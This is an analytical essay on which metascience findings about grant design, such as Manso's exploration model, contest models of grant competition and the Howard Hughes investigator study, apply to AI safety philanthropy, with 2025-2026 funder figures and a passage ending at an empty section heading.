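# Which metascience findings on funding design apply to AI safety philanthropy

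## How AI safety grants are made, and four ways the field differs from ordinary science

Metascience is the empirical study of how people fund, review, organise and carry out science. Part of it concerns funding design, the rules a funder uses to find, choose, pay, oversee and renew its grantees. Researchers in this area ask, for instance, whether longer grants lead scientists to try riskier projects, or whether expert panels can tell the best proposals from good ones. Much of their evidence comes from large public funders such as the US National Institutes of Health, which has a budget of more than $40 billion a year and decades of records on applicants, their review scores and their later publications.

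AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Some people in the field do technical research on how to control and test such systems, while others work on policy, computer security or training newcomers. Philanthropists pay for a large part of this work, mostly through discretionary grantmaking, in which named staff or advisers choose grants using their own judgement rather than panel scores or fixed rules. Grantmakers who want evidence on how to do this well have to take much of it from studies of funding in biology, medicine and other established sciences. They then have to judge whether those findings transfer, meaning whether they should be expected to hold in AI safety too.

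### Why a sound finding can fail elsewhere

Suppose economists compare established biologists on long, flexible grants with others on short, strict ones, and find that those on long grants wrote more highly cited papers. Even if the finding is correct for biologists, it depends on circumstances that everyone in the comparison shared. The biologists already had salaries and laboratories, so the grants affected what they worked on but had little effect on whether they stayed in science. Their field had journals and enough readers for citation counts to be informative. Waiting ten years for the answer was also acceptable.

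The same rule can have a different effect if any of these changes. For a 25-year-old programmer choosing between independent research and a job at an AI company, a long grant is mainly a job offer. Applicants also adapt to a funder's rules, especially when the funder is large. If a funder with half of a field's money starts to favour a certain kind of proposal, scientists with other ideas may drop them, whereas they could apply elsewhere if the funder were one agency among hundreds.

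So a grantmaker reading a study needs to know which conditions produced the result and whether AI safety shares them. Four conditions differ enough to matter: the scale of funding, the pool of applicants, how easily outcomes can be measured, and time pressure.

### Who gives the money

Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, but the field is now much better funded. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports totals of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). By September 2026 the organisation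 was on track to pass $1 billion for the year, with $352 million committed in August alone. It had not planned this increase, and in March its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) still warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026.

The best overview of the other funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from Manifund, a small funding platform. Manifund last updated it on 1 November, and many of its figures are estimates.

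| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m to $409m | over $1bn | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45m | 2 |
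| Six smaller funders together | about $32m | about $93m | 9 |

The table gives two 2025 figures for Coefficient because they cover different sets of grants. One is Manifund's total from the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, and the other is Coefficient's own figure for its portfolio. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is the least certain in the table. The Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, lists "AI resilience" among its three priority programmes. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants under that heading, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors, and its $200 million figure is a target from a hiring page that it has since taken down.

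The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through the S-process. This method calculates grants from how much evaluators and funders say each extra dollar would be worth. Lightcone Commons, new in 2026, uses a variant of it. Its $45 million figure is the amount it expected to grant in its first round, and it has since announced that the round is decided. The six smaller funders are the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Schmidt Sciences, BlueDot Impact, the GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund itself and the Transformative AI Fund.

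The 2026 column adds up to roughly $1.85 billion, more than half of it from Coefficient. The true total is somewhat lower because some money passes through two funders and is counted twice. There are also fewer donors than the table implies. Moskovitz funds most of Coefficient's work, put $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and backed Lightcone Commons alongside Tallinn.

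Much more funding may follow. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year, across all causes, once both companies are public. In September, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) described the next wave of safety money as dependent on those listings. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) mentions in passing that Anthropic had gone public by late November. Chen also suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth is heavily exposed to AI. If so, a crash in AI companies' valuations would hit nearly every large funder at once, a risk that scientists with government grants rarely have to consider.

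### Who decides

The number of people making the decisions has not kept up with the money. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, March 2026) put it at "maybe 30 to 60 people in the world". The staff column above adds up to 140, but that includes a share of operations and communications staff. Coefficient has 43 people on AI-focused grant teams, so an annual budget of $1 billion comes to about $23 million per person. A typical grant there needs active approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

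Part-timers also help decide grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used twelve evaluators in 2026 and has given about 40 people budgets for fast grants, while Lightcone Commons had confirmed fifteen evaluators. But together, these people influence well under a tenth of the year's money.

Coefficient Giving says that limited staff time is the main thing keeping it from doing more. 80,000 Hours quotes Luke Muehlhauser, one of Coefficient's managing directors, as saying that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that hiring one fewer usually leaves that money unspent for another year. These sources have a stake in the claim. Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder, and the guide's author used to work at Coefficient. Hazell had just left Coefficient for a grantmaking job at Astralis, and wrote the post to argue for more grantmakers. Also, on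 15 October, about five weeks after Coefficient announced that it was hiring aggressively, its careers page listed no open roles. Still, a funder that goes from $351 million to over $1 billion in a year without coming close to tripling its staff is very likely short of staff time.

It is less clear whether more grantmakers would find more good projects. Some time before the present boom, Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held the programme back. But he added that when the team looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. If good projects are scarcer than grantmakers, reading applications faster will not help much, and funders have to get new projects started themselves. Coefficient Giving has moved in that direction, most visibly with *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call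 for founders.

### What the grants pay for

A large part of the money does not go to research in the ordinary sense. Coefficient's technical safety team gave $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. That is 45 per cent of the $351 million Coefficient reports for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and 38 per cent of Manifund's wider total. The research share could be higher, since some security and policy grants pay for studies, or lower, since technical grants also pay for managers and offices. A fair guess is that research gets about half the money.

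The rest is varied. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* is a call for about $10 million of work, much of it policy work, on how countries other than the US and China can help make AI safe. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley nonprofit, close to the AI safety movement, that pays for news coverage of AI. BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation, has given 95 people a total of $5.7 million to switch careers.

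Studies of research grants do not cover any of this. A trial of how well reviewers rank medical grant proposals does not help a funder choose which newsroom to support, and funders of journalism or lobbying would do better to read evaluations of those fields. Even many of the technical grants differ from a standard research grant, because they build whole organisations instead of adding a project to an existing university laboratory. In 2026 Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, and its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab.

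### Scale

Five of the funders in Manifund's table have grant counts for 2025, totaling 511 grants. The National Institutes of Health has tens of thousands of grants running at any time. Economists who study such an agency often compare applicants who scored just above the funding cutoff with those who scored just below it, on the grounds that only luck separates them. This method requires a cutoff and many applicants near it, and an AI safety funder would usually have neither in its own records.

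The grants also vary greatly in size, from $12,000 to $160 million at Coefficient alone. BlueDot's 1,181 rapid grants average about $3,000, and the grant to Resolution is about 45 times as large as all of them together. An average effect per grant would therefore mean almost nothing. If a few very large grants determine how well a portfolio does, even a correct finding about typical grants applies to the part of the budget that matters least.

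Another difference is that the big AI safety funders say they are shorter of staff than of money. Studies of peer review generally take the budget as given and examine which proposals deserve it. For a funder short of staff, a review procedure that picks slightly better projects but takes twice the hours could do more harm than good, because other good grants would go unmade. Small open funds are in a different position. Grantmaking.ai, a project hosted by Manifund, had $1 million for 581 applications in 2026 and funded 33 of them. Its situation is much closer to that of a public science agency, so findings on how to ration money apply to it more easily.

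### Applicant pool

Applicants to science agencies are usually trained researchers with university posts. AI safety funders receive applications from a more varied group. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* invites individuals and companies as well as charities, from almost any country, and has only four required parts. BlueDot receives applications from career changers with no record in the field. Reviewers in medicine can rely on applicants' publications, but many of these applicants have none.

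AI safety applicants also have different alternatives to a grant. A professor who fails to win one normally keeps the professorship. An AI safety researcher may go to an AI company, where safety staff can earn millions of dollars a year, as Coefficient Giving notes about its own recruits. Catherine Brewer, a Coefficient grantmaker, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major lab and started an organisation with seed money from Coefficient. Both had other offers, and Brewer thinks a slower funder would probably have lost them. Her account deserves somewhat less weight because she is describing her own employer's grant. But it shows why the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened with a grant and what would have happened without it, may be larger in AI safety than in a field where applicants keep their jobs either way.

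Most AI safety money is not awarded through open applications. Funders that Manifund lists as open to general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8 per cent of the total. Coefficient runs open calls on particular topics but finds most of its grants through its own research. Macroscopic does not answer most proposals, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application process for AI safety work. For most AI safety money, the important choices come before proposals are reviewed, when a grantmaker decides whom to contact. Trials of peer review are little help with those choices because they test how well reviewers sort proposals.

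### Measurability of outcomes

Metascience relies on citations because they are easy to count and, in a settled field, somewhat related to quality. AI safety is largely preparadigmatic, meaning its members do not yet agree on its central problems, methods or standards of success. Coefficient Giving partly disputes this. Its chief executive wrote that by early 2025 technical progress was limited mainly by money and talent, and no longer by a lack of useful research paradigms. But in the same letter, the chief executive acknowledged that Coefficient has no single theory of how to make AI go well. Both can be true, because a funder may have plenty of promising experiments to pay for while nobody agrees on what result would show that the problem is solved.

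Several successes that people in the field point to would also barely register in citation counts. 80,000 Hours mentions a published scenario of how AI might develop, a widely reproduced chart of the length of tasks AI can complete, and a campaign that stopped a moratorium on state AI laws in the US. Lightcone Commons complains that there are "very few reliable proxies" for telling good grants from bad, and that fewer still are hard to game. So grantmakers rely on judgement. 80,000 Hours says they mostly use heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar past grants, and make rough calculations only for parts of a decision, such as how many people will come to a conference. Coefficient's global health staff aim for a stated return on each dollar, but its AI staff have no such target.

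The effect of a grant is hard to measure, even for the one that Coefficient's chief executive holds up as a model. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a side project of some students connected with an initiative at Stanford. The project became MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff; it now takes around 100 people at a time, and reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Counting papers in 2020 would not have identified it as promising. But the 80 per cent figure doesn't measure the programme's effect either, because MATS admits only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and many of the people it admits would probably have entered the field anyway. The funder also chose this example after the project had succeeded.

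### Time pressure

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts for advanced AI sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

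Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is now making progress at about twice the historical rate and that AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was under 4 per cent in even the most aggressive of their models. Simple extrapolations from several data series now give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The median date from their full model is February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match the new estimate.

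These dates are uncertain. METR would not be surprised by a rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and the forecasters published in a hurry and could not determine why their earlier model had failed. Their views also change quickly. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved one author's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group has also overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75. They calculated that at the 65 per cent pace, the passage from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

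Ordinary science moves more slowly. Research grants commonly last up to five years, and anyone studying their effects then waits several more years for citations to build up. A five-year grant that starts in January 2027 ends in January 2032, and a five-year citation count for its last papers is complete in 2037. Even the slower schedule's date, mid-2029, falls halfway through the grant. If a funder started a trial of grant lengths today and used citations to measure the outcome, the results would arrive long after the decisions they were meant to inform.

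The forecasts also affect how much the work is worth. On the November odds, a project that delivers its results in January 2028, and is useful only before AI surpasses top experts, has between about a one-third and a two-thirds chance of coming too late. AI safety grants already tend to be shorter than five years: Redwood's recommended grant covers two, and BlueDot's seed grants run for six to twelve months. But Coefficient's chief executive cites the MATS grant, which took years to show its value, to argue that the benefits of early grants compound. A footnote to the same passage raises the question of how long that will stay true as AI speeds up. For now Coefficient hedges, with one team planning for transformative AI within a few years and its other AI teams spreading their grants across both short and longer timelines.

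## Theoretical models of exploration and of grant competition

The time left for AI safety work also affects whether funders should back untried ideas. Economists call trying a method of unknown worth "exploration" and repeating a method with a known success rate "exploitation". In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) worked out when exploration is worthwhile and how to reward people for it.

### When a new method is worth trying

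Manso begins with one person who works for two periods, each of which ends in success or failure. In each period the person can use a known method or a new one. Manso assumes the new method seems less likely to succeed than the known one at the start, but would seem more likely to succeed after one success.

Suppose the known method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 40 per cent chance of being good. If it is good, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and if it is bad, 10 per cent. Its chance of success on the first try is therefore 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. Anyone with only one period left should stay with the known method, which has a 0.50 chance of success.

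With two periods, the first result also provides information. After a success, the new method is 86 per cent likely to be good and has a 79 per cent chance of succeeding again, so it makes sense to keep it. After a failure it is only 7 per cent likely to be good, and the person should go back to the known method. The expected number of successes is then:

- Known method in both periods: 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00
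- New method first, then whichever looks better: 0.42 + (0.42 × 0.79) + (0.58 × 0.50) = 1.04

Trying the new method costs 0.08 of a success in the first period and gains 0.12 in the second. Manso's general condition is that exploring pays when

p(new) ≥ p(known) − p(known) × d / (1 + d),

where d is the lead that the new method would have over the known one after a success. Here d is 0.29 and the last term comes to 0.11, so a sacrifice of 0.08 is worth making.

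The choice is close, though, and the known method would be the better choice if the new method had a 36 per cent chance of being good instead of 40. More time makes exploration more attractive, because there is more time to use what the first trial reveals. With three periods, exploring yields a total of 1.67 and staying with the known method yields 1.50.

Short timelines have the opposite effect. When the second period might come too late to matter, exploring is worthwhile only if the chance that it comes in time is above two-thirds. Under the November forecasts, that chance is at most two-thirds for work that delivers in January 2028, so exploring would do no better than not exploring. The success rates here are invented, so this result is no reason to stop funding new ideas. A period in the model is however long it takes to find out whether a method works, rather than a fixed year, so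 a funder who expects little time can still explore by choosing ideas whose failure would show within weeks.

### Shared results and unproven methods

So far only the person who ran the trial has used its result. Manso notes that a team should be willing to sacrifice more, because everyone benefits from one member's discovery. Suppose ten researchers face the choice above, and one of them tries the new method. The cost is still 0.08, but the expected gain in the second period is now 1.2 successes. The trial is worth making even if the chance that the second period matters is as low as 7 per cent. (If there is certainly no second period, sharing doesn't help.)

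Each researcher would still prefer a colleague to go first. Someone who stays with the known method and copies the colleague's success can expect 1.12 successes, while the colleague can expect 1.04. This is a good argument for philanthropic funding, since a funder can pay one person to take a risk that is worthwhile for the field but not for that person. But the argument depends on grantees publishing their results, including failures. A researcher who hasn't heard about a failed trial will still think the method has a 40 per cent chance of being good, when the correct figure is 7 per cent.

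A bigger difficulty in applying Manso's model to AI safety is that it assumes the known method has a known success rate. In *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), the researcher Dan Braun complained that jobs and funding in AI safety are biased against ambitious research. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering what happens inside neural networks), which is ambitious and popular, had probably been bad for the field because its researchers could have done something more useful. If people this close to the work disagree about whether a major research programme was worthwhile, it is hard to call any method in the field proven.

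Suppose the conventional method's 50 per cent is an average of two equally likely success rates, 90 per cent and 10 per cent. Starting with it and switching to the new method after a failure now gives 0.50 + (0.50 × 0.82) + (0.50 × 0.42) = 1.12 expected successes, while starting with the new method still gives 1.04. The better plan is to try the conventional method first and drop it if it fails. In a preparadigmatic field, novelty alone is therefore a weak reason to fund something, and funders have as much reason to test popular approaches as strange ones.

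Exploration also requires people to recognise success. In the original example, exploring is worthwhile only if the funder misreads fewer than one result in eight. If the funder misreads one in five, exploring yields 0.98 expected successes and is no longer worthwhile. AI safety grantmakers lack an agreed standard of success and could easily misread more than one result in eight.

### Paying people to explore

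In the second half of the model, Manso adds an employer or funder who wants a worker to explore. The worker can use the known method, use the new one or shirk, and would like to avoid the effort that both methods take.

Ordinary performance pay rewards each success. This discourages shirking, but it also pushes people towards the known method, which is more likely to succeed early. To encourage exploration, the funder has to tolerate early failure, or even reward it, and save the large rewards for late success. Under the best contract, someone who succeeds and then fails earns less than someone who fails and then succeeds, and can even earn less than someone who fails twice.

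Manso also finds that the funder must commit to the arrangement for the long term and give timely feedback so that explorers know whether to continue. The case for job security is less clear because the threat of dismissal discourages shirking but also makes people choose safe projects, and either effect can be stronger.

For a grantmaker, this suggests making a two-year grant, providing a useful review after the first year without putting the second year's money at risk, and basing renewal on what the grantee has achieved by the end. A six-month grant with renewal in doubt gives the grantee a reason to choose work that will look good in six months. Manso cites some supporting evidence, including a laboratory experiment in which pay of this kind encouraged innovation and a study in which firms innovated more if their venture capitalists tolerated failure. The next section covers the best-known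 test on working scientists, a comparison involving Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators.

AI safety funders would struggle to copy the reward for late success. The worker in Manso's model stays for both periods, but an AI safety researcher can leave for a company after the first. The funder must also be able to tell late success from late failure, and if AI timelines are short, results in the late period may not matter much.

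### How competition uses up the value of grants

Manso assumes that the funder has already found the right person. In an open round, the funder has to choose among many applicants, usually by asking them to write proposals. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, asked how much of a grant programme's value this writing uses up.

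In Gross and Bergstrom's model, each scientist has a project whose value the funder cannot see. The funder ranks the proposals and funds a fixed share of them. A stronger proposal takes more time, which the scientist could have spent on research. The funder can still learn about a project's value from its proposal, because Gross and Bergstrom assume that a good idea takes less work to write up convincingly than a poor one. Scientists choose how much effort to make by weighing the lost research time against their chance of winning. The programme's benefit is the value of the projects it funds minus the value of the science given up to write proposals.

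In the simplest case, a panel ranks proposals perfectly. Scientists whose projects are above a cutoff all write equally strong proposals, just strong enough that a scientist at the cutoff would gain nothing by applying. Those below the cutoff don't apply. When awards become scarcer, the cutoff rises, and winners have to put more work into their proposals to deter the next-best scientists from applying. In the extreme case of one award among a very large number of scientists, the effort of writing the proposal cancels out the full value of the project.

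Gross and Bergstrom illustrate the model with assumed values, not estimates from data. With those values and a perfect panel, writing proposals uses up about 58 per cent of the value of the funded projects if 45 per cent of scientists can win grants. The loss rises to 78 per cent if 15 per cent can win, and to 88 per cent if 5 per cent can.

Real panels make mistakes, which reduces wasted effort because applicants have less reason to polish a proposal if reviewers cannot tell an excellent one from a very good one. But private rewards such as promotion and prestige increase wasted effort, because they make everyone try harder without changing who wins. If these rewards are large and grants are few, the programme can do science more harm than good.

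### The grantmaking.ai round

The grantmaking.ai round of summer 2026 seems at first to be a clear case of this problem. At launch, it offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000 for work on existential risk from AI (Brooks 2026, *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*). Three reviewers aimed to decide everything within a month. The round made 33 grants from 581 applications (5.7 per cent), averaging about $30,300 each.

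Brooks gave no estimate of how long an application would take. If it took 10 hours, and an hour of an applicant's time is worth $50, the 581 applications cost about $290,000, nearly all of it spent by people who got nothing. The total depends heavily on the assumed time:

| Time per application | Cost of 581 applications | Share of the $1m |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $7,300 | 0.7% |
| 45 minutes | $21,800 | 2% |
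| 10 hours | $290,500 | 29% |
| 34 hours | about $1m | about 100% |

Other funders' estimates suggest that the true figure is nearer the top of the table. Manifund lists application times of about 15 minutes for BlueDot's rapid grants and 45 minutes for its larger ones. Astralis Foundation tells applicants to its middle powers call that the first stage should take under an hour if they already have a project in mind. These estimates come from the funders themselves and leave out the time people spend working out what to propose. Still, 10 hours seems too high for a typical application for a grant of this size.

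A low success rate is fairly normal for small open rounds. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction, funded eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. ACX Grants (2025), which is not limited to AI safety, funded 42 of 654. The European AI & Society Fund's *What we learnt from the Ecosystem Grants Programme open call* reports 159 applications for seven grants of about €30,000 each.

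A low success rate is not necessarily wasteful, either. Gross and Bergstrom object to competitions with fewer awards than good projects. If only 33 of the 581 projects were good, the round did what it should. In early July a member of the grantmaking.ai team commented under Brooks's post that money seemed plentiful and great applicants scarce. But the reviewers later endorsed 91 projects, 58 of which got no grant from the round. At the average grant size, funding all 91 would have cost about $2.8 million. The extra $1.8 million is roughly a thousandth of what AI safety funders expected to give in 2026.

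### Remedies, and what changes when applications are short

The simplest remedy is to fund more of the good projects. If there isn't enough money, Gross and Bergstrom favour a lottery among proposals that pass a quality bar, or rewards for completed work. The Corrigibility Research Fund has already paid $75,000 in prizes for existing research, alongside $132,000 in first-round grants. Gross and Bergstrom also suggest letting programme staff look for promising people, as most large AI safety funders do. They warn that both scouting and rewarding past work can favour people who are already successful and shut out newcomers.

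Gross and Bergstrom are sceptical that shorter application forms save applicants time. When Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council halved the length of its application in 2014, researchers spent more time on their proposals. In Gross and Bergstrom's account, effort depends on the value and number of grants, so applicants spend the saved time polishing. They acknowledge that this is one anecdote, but it is a reason not to assume that applicants spend only 45 minutes on a 45-minute form.

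Several features of AI safety funding should nevertheless reduce the waste. The model has a fixed number of awards, so applicants have to beat each other. If a funder instead accepts applications all year and supports anything above its bar, applicants gain nothing by going far beyond the bar. Applicants can also reuse their work. Grantmaking.ai let people paste in earlier applications, and Lightcone Commons imports applications from grantmaking.ai and Manifund. In global health, organisations can rarely reuse a failed proposal, according to *Reforming competitive global public health funding* (2026). Gross and Bergstrom treat applying to several funders as roughly equivalent to having a higher success rate.

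What applicants give up and what they gain also differ. A programmer who applies in the evening, before joining the field, gives up no safety research to do so. A grant that helps this person start a career gives them a private benefit that a fieldbuilding funder also wants them to have.

Gross and Bergstrom's model leaves out reviewers' time, which matters more when applications are short. If 581 people each spend 45 minutes applying, they spend 436 hours in total, while three reviewers who each spend 20 minutes on every application spend a total of 581 hours. Grantmaking.ai's reviewers screened out 143 applications, which presumably saved some of that time, but AI safety has far fewer capable reviewers than applicants. ACX Grants turned down some good ideas because its evaluators could not examine them in enough depth.

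AI writing tools make this worse. They make applying easier, and they weaken the assumption that good ideas are easier to write up, since a chatbot can produce a fluent proposal for a bad idea. Some funders have responded by automating part of the review. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind filters out submissions that appear to be AI-generated. CRANE, which funds cybersecurity research in the UK, used AI to reject half the applications to a call before anyone had read them (Times Higher Education, *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm*, 2026). After a backlash, it promised to reassess all of them (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed*, 2026).

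Even without AI, the link between a good idea and a strong proposal may be weakest for the exploratory work in Manso's model. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare two imaginary researchers who study AI-driven news systems. One works on a widely used English-language system and already has data and preliminary results. The other works on a language with few speakers and might need a year just to make the research possible. A panel could reasonably find the English project more feasible, but if panels always choose the more feasible project, the smaller language will remain poorly studied. A prize for completed work would not help the second researcher either, because they would need funding for that first year, before they had any results to reward.

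## Comparisons of funding people with funding projects

It is hard to get a year of groundwork funded as a project, because the researcher can promise little at the end of it. Person-based funding avoids this problem by supporting a researcher and letting them choose their projects. The best-known evidence for it comes from American biomedicine, where *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists on the two kinds of funding. The comparison tests, on working scientists, the prediction of Manso's model that people try riskier ideas when early failure does not end their funding.

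### The Howard Hughes investigators

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute is a large American charity that hires biologists with strong records and calls them "investigators". They stay at their universities, but the Institute pays their salaries and much of the cost of their laboratories. In the years that Azoulay and colleagues studied, an appointment lasted five years and the Institute usually renewed it at least once. The first review was lenient and reviewers gave detailed comments. Investigators could also switch to another line of research as soon as their current one looked unpromising.

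A typical National Institutes of Health grant pays for a project the scientist describes in advance, often with preliminary results. It lasts three to five years, and a scientist whose project has failed will struggle to renew it. Azoulay told MIT News that if funders want people to branch out, "the researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 investigators whom the Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. They compared these investigators with 393 scientists who relied on ordinary grants and had won prizes for promising young biologists, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships. A comparison with average grantees would have been unfair because the Institute picks outstanding scientists.

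Even these prize winners had somewhat weaker records than the investigators. To correct for this, Azoulay and colleagues estimated each scientist's chance of an appointment from characteristics such as field, career stage and earlier publications, and gave more weight to prize winners who resembled investigators on these measures. They then compared how each group's output changed after the appointment date, which removed any constant gap between the groups.

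In the preferred estimates, an appointment raised a scientist's total number of papers by 39 per cent and the number among the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. The investigators also had more failures, publishing 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier paper, after adjusting for the papers' age. The keywords on their papers changed more, which suggests that they moved into new topics.

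### Better funding or better choices

Weighting can correct only for differences recorded in the data, and the Institute's reviewers knew more than the data show. Suppose two biologists had identical publication records in 1993, but one had an unpublished result that was about to open up a new field. A good panel would choose that biologist. Weighting would treat the two as equivalent, so the chosen biologist's later famous papers would look like an effect of the funding. Comparing changes over time doesn't help, because the two publication records differ only after the appointment.

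Azoulay and colleagues answer that if the panel had simply picked rising stars, failures should not have increased. This is reasonable, but the increase in failures is weaker evidence than it seems. If total output rose by 39 per cent and failures by 35 per cent, failures made up about the same share of an investigator's papers as before. The share of papers in the top 1 per cent rose by about two-fifths. Riskier work should normally raise both shares. A scientist with a bigger laboratory and no change in attitude to risk would also publish more papers of every kind, including bad ones. The calculation is rough because it combines separate estimates, each with its own margin of error, but it makes the change of topics the better evidence that investigators took more risks.

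Prestige is another possible explanation, because scientists may cite a paper more once its author has a famous title. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014) tested this in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* by counting citations to papers that investigators had published before their appointment, because the appointment could not have changed the quality of those papers. Citations rose only slightly and briefly afterwards, so prestige probably explains little of the 96 per cent. The rise was larger for papers of uncertain quality and for scientists who had been less well known. Both conditions are common in AI safety, so a grant from a respected funder may do more there to make someone look successful.

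The result is what one would expect if the Howard Hughes scheme helped, but also roughly what one would expect if the Institute were very good at choosing people. A trial could separate these explanations by choosing randomly among equally strong finalists, but Azoulay and colleagues had no such lottery to study.

### A bundle of ingredients

Even if the funding did cause the improvement, the study cannot show which part of it mattered. The investigators simultaneously had proven records, long terms, a lenient first review, detailed feedback, freedom to change direction and more money than most of their peers. A funder that copies only one of these features might get none of the effect. Some may only work together, since freedom to change direction is little use to someone who must show results in six months.

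In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) isolated the effect of a grant's length. They asked a representative sample of American academics how a hypothetical grant, with randomly varied size and length, would change their research. Longer grants made only tenured academics more willing to take risks. Most effects were small, and the academics were very reluctant to give up money for more time. Myers and Tham concluded that a grant's design probably affects who applies more than what the winners do.

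The survey respondents were answering questions about hypothetical grants, and they may not know how they would behave with real ones. They also had university jobs. For an independent AI safety researcher, a three-year grant also provides three years of job security, so it might encourage risks that an untenured professor with the same grant would avoid. The survey can't show whether this happens, but it is evidence against assuming that longer grants lead everyone to take more risks.

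### Person-based grants in AI safety

The GTR AI Safety Fund is the AI safety funder that most openly funds people rather than projects. Its donor, the German technology investor Jan Beckers, committed €50 million to be spent over three to seven years, according to the press release *German Tech Investor Jan Beckers Commits €50 Million* (2026). Manifund says the fund supports individuals at any career stage and young organisations, and doesn't set projects for them. Applicants send a CV and a proposal of one to three pages, so the fund still considers their plans.

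Beckers' commitment is for three to seven years, but it does not guarantee any one grantee funding for that long. The fund could afford long grants. At €100,000 a year each, €50 million would support 100 researchers for five years, excluding running costs. But the fund has not published the size of its grants, which range from money for initial research or computing to support for building an organisation over several years. The grantees that Manifund names are all organisations or initiatives, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

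Career transition grants also fund a person rather than a project. BlueDot Impact offers up to $200,000 to people switching to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, and in September 2026 Coefficient Giving handed its own career transition programme to BlueDot. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations, offers up to $500,000 and says it has supported 200 career transitions.

AI2050, a Schmidt Sciences fellowship programme, mainly supports university researchers, so its fellows resemble Howard Hughes investigators more than most AI safety grantees do. However, the programme covers beneficial AI in general, and only some fellows work on safety. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, was for years the best-known source of small grants to individuals.

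| Scheme | Proven people | Long term | Lenient first review | Detailed feedback | Freedom to change direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howard Hughes investigators | Yes | Five years, usually renewed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Any career stage | Possible, no standard length | – | Strategic and practical support | Probably, within its areas |
| Career transition grants | Many new to the field | Usually a single grant | – | – | Within the new field |
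| AI2050 fellowships | Mostly academics | A few years | – | – | Within a list of problems |
| Long-Term Future Fund, individuals | Some | Usually months | New application for more money | – | Varied by grant |

A dash means that the term is absent or unclear. The two columns on review and feedback have many dashes, a difference from the Howard Hughes scheme. Review and feedback both have a large role in Manso's model.

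### How long the money lasts

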